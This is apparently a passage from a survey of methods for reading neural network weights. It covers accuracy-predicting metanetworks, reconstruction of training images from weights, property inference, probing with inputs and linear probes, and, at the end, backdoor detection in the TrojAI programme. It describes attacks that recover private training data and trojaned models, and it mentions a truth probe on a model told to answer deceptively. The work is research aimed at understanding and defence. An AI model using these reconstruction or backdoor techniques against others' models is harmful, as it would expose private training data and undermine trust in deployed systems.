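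Ma and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained metanetworks on narrow networks and tested them on much wider ones. A wider network can compute the same function as a narrow one. For example, duplicating both hidden neurons of the XOR network and halving their outgoing weights leaves the outputs unchanged. In the worked example above, this would raise the total from 7 to 10, but the average over the hidden layer would stay at 1.5. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced sums with averages and scaled each weight by the width of the layer before it. In a stricter version, weights enter only through matrix multiplication, so that networks with nearly the same function get similar predictions.

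Both changes helped on every task, but only the stricter version kept a nearly constant score on networks up to 42 times wider than those in its training data. It did so only when the wide networks had been trained under a rule called μP, which adjusts the starting weights and learning rates as width grows so that training proceeds similarly at every width. With the standard settings, the score fell. μP and the standard settings are the same at the width of the narrow networks, so the metanetwork had the same training data in both cases, and the difference came entirely from how the wider test networks had been trained.

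The most direct evidence comes from a version of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' metanetwork that summarises each layer immediately, without any message passing between neurons. Like the layer statistics, it has no information about which neuron connects to which, so shuffling the connections within a layer would ruin the classifier but leave the prediction unchanged. On ResNet-18 it predicted accuracy about as well as the full version, with an R² of 0.941 against 0.945. Unterthiner and colleagues had found something similar with a predictor that received every weight in order. Shuffling the parameters within convolutional layers changed its accuracy estimates by less than 5 percentage points on average. Shrinking all the weights to a tenth of their size changed the estimates by more than 11 points, even though this wouldn't change any answer of a ReLU network without biases.

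These predictors are therefore good at estimating the accuracy of new networks from a training process covered in their training data, but much less reliable for a network of unknown origin. Anyone with suitable labelled data can test such a network directly, which Unterthiner and colleagues expected to be a very strong baseline. About 400 labelled examples are enough to measure its accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

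## What weights retain of the training data

Metanetworks can often identify the dataset a classifier was trained on, but they do so by comparing many networks, which doesn't show how the information got into the weights. It gets there partly because each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a sum of small adjustments, one for each example. For some networks, the trained weights satisfy an equation that one can try to solve for the examples.

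### The linear case

A linear classifier with weight vector w computes w·x and picks class +1 or −1 from the sign of the result. The gradient of w·x with respect to w is x, so each training step adds a multiple of each example to w. If w starts at zero, w is always a weighted sum of the training examples.

With the logistic loss, the usual one for two classes, an example's contribution shrinks roughly exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about it. After long training, only the examples nearest the boundary still matter. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that w ends up pointing in the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples (recounted in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023). These examples are called support vectors, and w is a weighted sum of them alone.

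Suppose A = (2, 0) and C = (3, −1) have the label +1 and B = (0, 2) has the label −1. The maximum-margin classifier without a bias is w = (½, −½), which equals ¼A − ¼B. Its outputs are 1 for A, −1 for B and 2 for C. C is not on the margin, so it doesn't appear in the sum, and nobody could recover it from w. Nobody could recover A and B either, because two weights are not enough to determine their four coordinates. For example, a training set containing only (1, −1), labelled +1, leads to the same w.

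### The margin stationarity equation

Neural networks usually have far more weights than inputs. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) extended the linear result to many of them, proving that training drives the weights towards a solution of

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, f is the network's output, yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1) of example xᵢ, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. The coefficients λᵢ are never negative and are zero for every example not on the margin. For a linear classifier, the gradient is xᵢ, so the formula reduces to the sum of support vectors.

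In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, if an example switches a neuron on, the gradient with respect to that neuron's incoming weights is the example multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. Otherwise, the gradient is zero. Each neuron's incoming weights are therefore a mixture of the margin examples that switch it on. Different examples switch on different neurons, so a thousand neurons can contain many different mixtures of the same few images. This makes it possible to separate images that could not be recovered from a single mixture.

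The theorem applies only to homogeneous networks, meaning those where multiplying all the weights by a positive factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The XOR network is homogeneous, since doubling its weights quadruples its output. Networks with skip connections, or with biases after the first layer, generally aren't. Training must use the logistic loss and infinitesimally small steps, and the network must at some point classify every example correctly. Even then, the weights converge only in direction, and only in the limit of infinite training. The solution also may not have the largest possible margin, because the equation is only a first-order condition for maximizing the margin.

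### Recovering training images

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) treated the xᵢ and λᵢ as unknowns and used only the trained weights to look for values that satisfy the equation. They started from random noise images and adjusted them by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the two sides, with penalties for negative λᵢ and for pixels outside the valid range.

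The main networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and a single output. One learned to separate animals from vehicles using 500 CIFAR-10 images, and another to separate odd from even digits using 500 MNIST images. The CIFAR network classified 77.6% of new images correctly, and the MNIST network 88.0%. The CIFAR network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which gives one equation, and its 500 training images contain about 1.5 million pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns.

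The attack recovered dozens of recognisable, slightly noisy training images from each network. Simpler methods did much worse. Inspecting the incoming weights of the 1,000 first-layer neurons revealed at most three or four that looked like a training image, and searching for inputs that produced extreme outputs gave blurry class averages. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts.

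The conditions were favourable, however, because training lasted a million passes through the data and the first layer started from unusually small weights. Reconstructions were worse with standard starting weights, and the method failed on convolutional networks. Haim and colleagues also produced about 100,000 candidate images per network and picked the good ones by comparing them with the real training set, which an attacker wouldn't have.

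### Extending the attack

Some of these restrictions turned out to be unnecessary. Buzaglo and colleagues adapted the equation to more than two classes. They obtained 101 good reconstructions from a ten-class network and 40 from a two-class one, each trained on 500 images, probably because more classes put more examples on a margin.

They also showed that weight decay leads to nearly the same equation by a simpler route. Weight decay of strength μ adds ½μ‖θ‖² to the loss. When training has converged, the gradient of the total is zero, so

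θ = −(1/μ) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ)

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. This doesn't require a homogeneous network, a particular loss or endless training. It allowed Buzaglo and colleagues to recover images from networks with standard starting weights and from a small convolutional network. They also recovered some images from a network with 5,000 training examples, at lower quality.

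Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, attacked a more common kind of classifier. Many developers pass their images through a large pretrained model and train only a small network on the resulting lists of features (embeddings). Oz and colleagues trained classifiers this way on 100 photographs each, recovered embeddings from the small networks' weights, and searched for images that the pretrained model maps to those embeddings. Many results clearly resembled training photographs, and most of the two-class classifiers were over 95% accurate on new images. The researchers also found good reconstructions without consulting the training set, by clustering the recovered embeddings and turning one representative per cluster back into an image.

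According to *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025), a network's whole training set can be reconstructed only if the network has more parameters than the number of training examples times the number of values in each. The theory covers networks with a random first layer, where only the last layer is trained. With the squared loss, the last layer's weights are a weighted sum over all the examples, so reconstruction isn't limited to examples at the margin. In experiments on two-layer networks and ResNets, the same threshold applied to the number of last-layer weights.

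This requirement is demanding. To recover 100 CIFAR-10 images from an ordinary two-layer network, Iurada and colleagues gave the last layer four times the threshold number of weights, which means a hidden layer of about 123,000 neurons. The full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images and 154 million pixel values, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. Iurada and colleagues suspect that recovering a whole dataset well below the threshold is impossible because the weights don't have enough bits. Even then, some individual examples could still be recoverable, and unusual ones may be at greater risk.

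For the ordinary networks, this attack also needs the last layer's weights from before training. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) also uses the first layer's starting weights to make the search easier. Without weight decay, every update to a first-layer neuron's incoming weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the SVD of the layer's total change can reveal the subspace that contains the data. Restricting the search to that subspace roughly halved the network width needed for reconstruction on synthetic data that filled 30 of 60 dimensions. The experiments on real images used 10 or 100 from CIFAR-10.

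### Many training sets fit the same weights

Nothing guarantees that the search has a unique solution, and Haim and colleagues admitted that they didn't know why it found real images. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved by merging and splitting examples that there are infinitely many solutions for two-layer networks. A suitable point between two margin examples can replace them both if they have the same label and switch on the same neurons, much as (1, −1) replaced A and B in the linear example. Two points on either side of an example can also replace it. If the training data don't span the whole input space, some alternative training sets are arbitrarily far from the real one.

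The attack therefore depends on prior knowledge, such as the range of pixel values. Refael and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to every pixel before training without telling the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions captured only vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5 they failed completely. In an experiment on synthetic data, runs that satisfied the equation about equally well differed greatly in how close they came to the real examples.

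Refael and colleagues also conclude that networks closer to full convergence leak less, because their examples can be split further apart. Haim and colleagues got better images after longer training, which seems to contradict this, but the two results concern different attackers. Convergence makes the equation more accurate, which helps an attacker who starts near the right answer. It also admits more distant false answers, which can mislead an attacker without that starting point. The first case seems more realistic for ordinary photographs, since the usual range of pixel values is well known. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also infer a secret shift from the network itself.

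An attacker who already has a pool of possible training examples only needs to identify which ones were used, which is easier than reconstructing them from the weights. *ImpMIA* (2025) does this by using the margin equation to check which candidates best account for the weights. It describes full reconstruction as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

### Property inference

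The goal of property inference is to learn a fact about the whole training set, such as the proportion of women in a set of photographs, without recovering any individual example. *Inference Attacks* (2024) describes the standard procedure. The attacker collects data similar to the target classifier's and assembles many training sets, some with the property and some without. The attacker trains a "shadow" classifier on each set, trains a metanetwork to predict from a shadow classifier's weights whether its data had the property, and then applies the metanetwork to the target.

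Ateniese, Mancini and colleagues introduced this approach in *Hacking smart machines with smarter ones*, which first appeared in 2013. They suggested that a company could use it to learn trade secrets from a competitor's product. According to *Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* (2021), they attacked hidden Markov models, which describe sequences, and support vector machines. A support vector machine can be an especially easy target because many versions store their support vectors.

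The same approach worked poorly on deep fully connected networks, partly because a flat list of weights depends on the order of the neurons. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) summarises two ways that Ganju and colleagues (2018) removed this dependence. One is to sort each layer's neurons by a fixed rule before flattening the weights. For example, sorting the XOR network's neurons by bias gives the same list whichever neuron came first.

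The other technique is to treat each layer as a set. *Lessons Learned* (2022) explains that each layer gets its own small network, which processes each neuron's weights and bias, and another network combines the results into a prediction. For the XOR network, the small network would process (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1), and its two outputs would be added, so the order of the neurons wouldn't matter. Neither technique removes the rescaling symmetry. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) extended the set-based version to convolutional networks with up to eight layers.

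The attacker controls how the shadow classifiers are trained, so can make them differ only in the property of interest. This avoids some of the shortcuts available in a model zoo. But the attacker may not know the target's training settings, and metanetworks often do badly on networks that were trained differently. The attacker also has to choose in advance which property to look for.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a public base model and a fine-tuned version of it to estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each domain. It averages the two models' weights in different proportions to approximate the missing snapshots from training, then converts geometric features of these averaged models into domain shares. In controlled experiments, its average error was as low as 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, two older language models.

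### The neural feature ansatz

Weights also contain information about which input features the network uses. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022 preprint, published in 2024), Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a simple way to extract this information. Their "neural feature ansatz" (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) relates two matrices.

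The first is WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. Its diagonal entry for an input feature is the sum of the squared weights on that feature. The second, G, is the average gradient outer product. To compute it, one takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input at each training example, multiplies every pair of its entries to form a matrix, and averages these matrices. As *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains, a diagonal entry of G is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one feature, and an off-diagonal entry measures how similar the sensitivities to two features are. The ansatz is that in a trained network WᵀW is roughly proportional to G, or to a power of G such as its square root.

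For the XOR network, every entry of WᵀW is 2. Inside the square, the output's slopes in the two inputs are either both +1 or both −1, so every entry of G is 1. The two matrices are exactly proportional, and both show that only the sum of the inputs matters. The ansatz is useful because computing WᵀW requires only the weights, while computing G also requires data. If the ansatz holds, the strongest input directions in a layer's SVD are the ones that most affect the output on typical training data.

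The ansatz can't hold for arbitrary weights, however. In the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), tripling the second neuron's incoming weight and dividing its outgoing weight by three leaves the function and G unchanged, but makes x₂ look nine times as important as x₁ in WᵀW. If the inputs are independent and positive half the time, the cosine similarity of WᵀW and G, the usual test of the ansatz, falls from 0.89 to 0.70. Training has to prevent such imbalances for the ansatz to work. The example also suggests that the similarity can be fairly high despite a large error about individual features.

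In linear networks, balanced layers are enough for the ansatz to hold. If f(x) = W₂W₁x and W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, then G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)², so W₁ᵀW₁ is exactly the square root of G. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that with L linear layers the exponent is 1/L instead of ½. If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay eventually makes the relation hold. They also constructed nonlinear networks that violate the ansatz while fitting their training data arbitrarily well.

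Most of the evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore empirical. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' examples include a network with five hidden layers that detects rosy cheeks in photographs, and *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) applied the ansatz to small networks that do modular arithmetic. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives a relation, instead of guessing one, from the same weight-decay condition that helped Buzaglo and colleagues recover images. At convergence, WᵀW equals −1/μ times a sum over the training examples, in which each term multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input by that input. This relation is exact for any layer that multiplies its input by W, but it contains the training inputs and the loss, so it is harder to interpret as a list of important features.

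*The Reference Matters* (2026) shows that, to first order in the learning rate, the change in WᵀW during fine-tuning reflects how training on the new task shifts the layer's input features. Subtracting the pretrained model's WᵀW from the fine-tuned model's helps separate what fine-tuning added from what was already there.

Even a perfect match between WᵀW and G would show only what the network is sensitive to. In Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example, the weights (1, −1) give the two channels equal diagonal entries in each matrix, even though the second channel contains no information about the class.

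### Knowing the data and knowing the rule

Even a perfectly recovered training set may not show which rule a network learned. If the set is the four rows of the XOR table, the network could be counting ones or taking an absolute difference, since both rules fit all four examples. Which rule it learns depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the course of training as well as on the data.

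Recovered data can still suggest what to look for. If photographs reconstructed from a fish classifier showed anglers' hands, or property inference indicated that most of the fish pictures it was trained on contained hands, someone might suspect that the network relies on fingers to recognize fish, as do the models that Sharkey and colleagues mention. Checking this would require testing how the network responds to pictures of fish with no hands in them, or tracing how it computes its answer.

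## Probing a network with inputs and with linear classifiers

Someone who suspects that a fish classifier relies on fingers can test this by running it on suitable pictures instead of reading its weights. The main alternatives to reading weights are two different methods that involve running the network, both called "probing". In one, the probes are inputs. Researchers feed the same inputs to many networks, and they predict a property of each network from its outputs. More often, the probe is a small linear classifier that researchers train on one network's activations to test whether the activations carry some piece of information.

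### Learned probe inputs

Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, borrow an analogy from computer security. An analyst with an unknown program can study its code or can run it and watch what it does. Metanetworks that process weights are like studying the code. The alternative is to run each network f on k fixed inputs and give the outputs to a predictor C:

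ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(p_k))

Gradient descent adjusts the pixels of each probe along with the weights of the predictor C, so that C can predict the property more accurately from the networks' outputs. The weights of the networks in the zoo stay fixed.

A network's outputs depend only on the function it computes, so parameter symmetries cannot affect them. A useful probe is an input on which networks with different properties give different outputs. For example, the XOR network that counts and the one that takes an absolute difference disagree on the input (½, ½).

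Kahana and colleagues found that probes optimised pixel by pixel did no better than random synthetic inputs, apparently because they overfit. Their method, ProbeGen, produces all the probes with one shared generator, a stack of linear layers without activation functions. Such a stack can't express more than a single linear layer, but gradient descent tends to reach simpler solutions with it, and the probes are more structured.

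The table compares the methods on four zoos. In two, each network represents one image by mapping a pixel's coordinates to its brightness, and the task is to identify what the image shows (scored by accuracy). The other two contain small CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the task is to rank them by how well they generalise (scored by Kendall's τ).

| Method | Digit images | Clothing images | CIFAR-10, Unterthiner's zoo | CIFAR-10, "Wild Park" zoo |
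|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Graph metanetwork | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Graph metanetwork plus 128 probes | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| 128 directly optimised probes | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen, 128 probes | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |

ProbeGen also takes little compute. On CIFAR-10 classifiers it needed 3.4 billion arithmetic operations, while the graph metanetwork needed 94.6 billion. The image results are less impressive than they look, because running a network that encodes an image on enough coordinates reproduces the image. Random coordinates reached 0.856 on the clothing images, not far below ProbeGen.

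On ProbeGen's probes, which don't resemble anything recognizable, accurate classifiers give confident answers and inaccurate ones spread their probabilities more evenly. A predictor given only this spread, measured as entropy, for each probe reached a τ of 0.877 on the Wild Park zoo. A good deal of ProbeGen's score therefore comes from a correlation between confidence and accuracy that holds in this zoo, and the predictor could presumably overestimate the accuracy of a classifier that was confidently wrong.

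Probing with inputs works on a classifier that one can only query over the internet. But the outputs must mean the same thing in every network, so it doesn't work on a collection of classifiers with different classes. It also gives no information about individual layers.

### How much a finite set of inputs can reveal

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a network has q parameters and smooth ("analytic") activation functions such as tanh, almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough to distinguish all the functions it can express. The nine-parameter XOR network would need at most 19 inputs if it used tanh instead of ReLU.

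For ReLU networks no finite number is enough. Whatever inputs one picks, there is a gap between two of them, and three neurons can put a narrow peak inside the gap:

ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − b) + ReLU(x − c)

With b midway between a and c, this is zero everywhere except between a and c. On the chosen inputs, a network that computes it gives the same outputs as one that always outputs zero. Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for ReLU networks. With enough random inputs, any network that agrees with the target on all of them is probably close to it on average. This does little to rule out rare behaviour, because a peak that random inputs rarely hit hardly changes the average.

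Recording the hidden activations as well reduces the number of inputs needed. Given a layer's inputs and outputs, one can find its weights by solving a set of linear equations. If the activation functions are smooth and one-to-one, slightly more inputs than the widest layer has neurons are enough for almost all choices of weights. However, the order of the neurons then matters again, so HiddenProbe, which Sarangi and colleagues built on this idea, needs a predictor that ignores the order. It outperformed earlier probing methods on their benchmarks. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes a metanetwork that processes weights but can also use probing, by starting from each neuron's responses to learned probes.

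### ProbeX and model families

Training probe inputs requires running and differentiating through many networks at once, which is computationally demanding for large ones. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues avoid this in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) by probing a single layer. Their method, ProbeX, multiplies learned vectors by one weight matrix and passes the results to a small predictor. It never runs the network, so despite its name it is a metanetwork that reads one layer's weights.

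A linear classifier can read a network's weights, even though hidden neurons have no fixed order, because most public models are fine-tuned copies of a few popular ones. Horwitz and colleagues call all the descendants of one model a Model Tree. Among about 250,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, 20 trees covered half.

One experiment tested whether ancestry matters by training two groups of 500 small ResNets, each network on 25 of 50 possible classes. In the first group, every network started from its own random weights. In the second, all the networks started from the same network, which had been trained for one pass through data from other classes. A linear metanetwork predicted which classes each network was trained on with 84.4% accuracy when the networks shared a starting point, and 50.2%, no better than guessing, when they didn't. The metanetwork became less accurate on the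 original tree of networks when its training set also included trees descended from other starting networks.

The main benchmark, Model Jungle, poses a similar problem with large image models, each fine-tuned on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The table shows results from *The Reference Matters*, given as the percentage of classes correctly marked as used or unused in fine-tuning. Guessing would score 50%. The last three columns are for vision transformers with different pretraining.

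| Method | ResNet-101 | Supervised | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 65.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| ProbeX, enlarged | 89.9 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| MVProbe | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| MVProbe, pretrained weights subtracted | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| MVProbe, learned reference subtracted | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

ProbeX misses some changes to a layer's weights when it uses fewer probe vectors than the layer has inputs. For example, multiplying the XOR network's incoming weights by the vector (1, 0) returns only the weights on x₁, so any change to the weights on x₂ goes undetected. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) points out this limitation and introduces MVProbe, which therefore also probes the transposed weight matrix Wᵀ and the products WᵀW and WWᵀ.

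*The Reference Matters* doubts that the blind spot explains much, because models given still higher products didn't consistently beat control models of the same size. Subtracting the pretrained weights helped more on three of the four families. Subtracting the same matrix from every model adds no information, so it must help by making the small differences due to fine-tuning easier to learn from.

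Because ProbeX relies on ancestry, it must be retrained for every new tree, although this takes less than ten minutes.

### Linear probes on activations

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes with classifiers trained on the activations of two image networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Suppose h is the list of activations in some layer and we want to know whether it carries the answer to a yes-or-no question about the input. The probe gives the probability of "yes" as

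p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer) over labelled examples. The network itself doesn't change.

On the four corners, the hidden activations of the XOR network are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). If we train a probe on these to predict XOR, its weight vector w converges to the direction (1, −2), which matches the network's outgoing weights. No probe on this layer can determine whether x₁ is on, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations.

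If we add a third hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x₁) and has an outgoing weight of 0, the network's outputs stay the same, but a probe can now recover x₁ perfectly. This illustrates the central objection to linear probes, which is that they show that information is present but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. They recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses. Knowing that the information is present is enough for some uses, though, such as a monitor that only has to raise an alarm.

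Real networks contain information that their answers don't reflect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared a linear probe's predictions with language models' answers from the same runs, on questions about which of two things causes the other. The models could encode the direction of causation and still fail to express it in their yes-or-no answers.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog", for example, had the same tag wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

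"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reports tests of part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on tags assigned to words at random, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because this probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real tags shows very little about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't help.

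Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have given higher accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its probing method did well on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection seems fair, because activations that identify a word already contain everything needed to look up its tag. Selectivity therefore partly measures how easily a word's identity can be read from a layer.

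Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to whatever shortcut seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used them to check whether its probes detected only how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from. It shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, so that the control probes could use position but nothing else. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

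### Erasing the information

Control tasks don't address whether the network uses what the probe finds. For that, one has to intervene. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction and lets the network carry on:

h̃ = h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (1, −2), this turns the XOR network's activations (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.4) and leaves (0, 0) and (2, 1) unchanged. The output is now 0 on all four corners, and accuracy falls to 50%. Erasing the direction of the spare x₁ neuron does not change the output. The probes for XOR and x₁ were equally accurate, so probe accuracy could not have predicted this difference. Elazar and colleagues also found that, in language models, a probe's performance need not correlate with how important the information is to the task.

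A null result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer in another way. Researchers therefore often fit a new probe after each erasure and erase again until no linear probe succeeds, though this risks removing other information too.

We can also copy the component along w from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (0, 0). The activations become (0.2, −0.4) and the output changes from 0 to 1, which suggests that the component is sufficient to produce the answer. But a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative value such as −0.4, and in a deeper network it would be hard to know whether such activations reveal the normal mechanism or trigger an abnormal one.

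### Off the training distribution

Linear probes often do worse on data unlike their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on simple changes such as negation. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for a writer's language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on essays from other collections, apparently because they had learned to recognise languages and topics instead. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports difficulties with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

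Sometimes the information is present in a form that a linear probe can't read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will succeed. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.64 and a nonlinear probe reached 0.76. Under standard decoding, the nonlinear probe did little or no better than the linear one.

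Other probes transfer well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon mostly worked on others, although they were 7 to 14% more accurate on the one they were trained on. In *H-Probes* (2026), probes for hierarchical structure trained on trees one or two levels deep transferred to trees three or four levels deep. Most failures involve properties that are easily confused with something else in the training data, so a high score on held-out examples from the same source is weak evidence that a probe detects the intended property.

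### Comparing a probe with the network's weights

A linear probe's w is a direction in activation space, and so are the weights on either side of the layer, so we can check a probe without running the network. If a later neuron has incoming weights r, then moving the activations a distance α along a unit vector w changes that neuron's input by α(r·w). If r·w is zero for everything that takes input from the layer, the movement can't affect the output on any input. For the spare x₁ neuron, w is (0, 0, 1) and the outgoing weights are (1, −2, 0). Their dot product is 0, which proves that the network doesn't use the spare neuron, while erasure could only have suggested it.

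A probe's weights w can also be compared with the outgoing weights of individual neurons. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A neuron with outgoing weights v therefore changes the probe's score by v·w for each unit of its activation, so the comparison identifies the neurons that write the information. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) similarly classifies neurons by the cosine similarity between their incoming and outgoing weights, without using a probe.

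However, the cosine is rarely exactly zero in trained networks, and it isn't obvious what a cosine of 0.1 or 0.3 means. The cosine can also change when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's function. For example, a probe that reads only the XOR network's overlap neuron has a cosine of −0.89 with the outgoing weights, but −0.55 after the earlier rescaling by three.

Comparing a probe's direction with the network's weights doesn't always produce a readable result. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) multiplied probe directions by the weights that turn a language model's final activations into scores for words, and got meaningless fragments. The model may still use these directions, since later layers could read them before those weights are applied.

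The cosine between two probes also counts directions in which the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studied activations with 8,192 dimensions, of which fewer than 100 mattered much. The ordinary cosine between two truth probes predicted how well one would work on the other's data with an R² of 0.56. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the activations raised this to 0.98. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success is expected. It can't be computed from weights alone.

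Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested directly whether a probe's geometry identifies what a model uses. They took a truth probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively, and split the activations into 16,384 candidate features with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set). They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 of each ranking had only 12 features in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

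Removing 16 features that ranked high for both alignment with the probe and effect on the output flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. The selection method partly explains the larger effect of the first group, because the researchers chose those features for their effect on the output. The small effect of the features chosen for alignment is more informative. Removing 16 features chosen by a combination of alignment and activity on real inputs flipped 17.6%, nearly three times as many as with alignment alone.

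## Detecting hidden backdoors from weights

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a classifier might read every traffic sign correctly except those marked with a certain coloured shape. Ordinary test images don't contain the shape, so the classifier passes accuracy tests that use them. Atkinson recommended reading weights because of rare behaviour like this.

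Methods for reading weights have also faced their hardest tests in backdoor detection. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues detected backdoors almost perfectly with a metanetwork, but they had trained the backdoored networks themselves and knew which ones had backdoors. In a US government programme, by contrast, one group trained the networks, and other groups had to judge which had backdoors without seeing the networks.

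### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began the TrojAI programme in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), addresses the scenario in which an organisation receives a finished network from a supplier and has to decide whether to trust it.

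The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task, such as recognising traffic signs, finding objects in photographs, answering questions about a text, detecting malware or steering an agent through a simulated world. Across all rounds, the test team released or tested 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, it published some networks with labels for the competing teams to develop detectors with, and kept the rest on a server at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The teams submitted programs that ran offline on that server and estimated the probability that each network had a backdoor.

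A team could submit again about every 12 hours, so in principle it could tune its detector to the hidden networks by trial and error. To check for this, the test team divided the hidden networks into a test set and a holdout set. In one round of image classifiers, detectors often did better on the published networks than on the hidden ones, but not much better on the test set than on the holdout set. The scores on the hidden networks therefore seem trustworthy, at least for that round.

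The test team also tried to stop irrelevant differences from affecting the results. A badly trained network makes mistakes that can look like a backdoor, so the team released only networks that were accurate enough. It also made them more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary network. Reese and colleagues report that such confusions still caused false alarms throughout the programme.

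### Norms, ranks and eigenvalues

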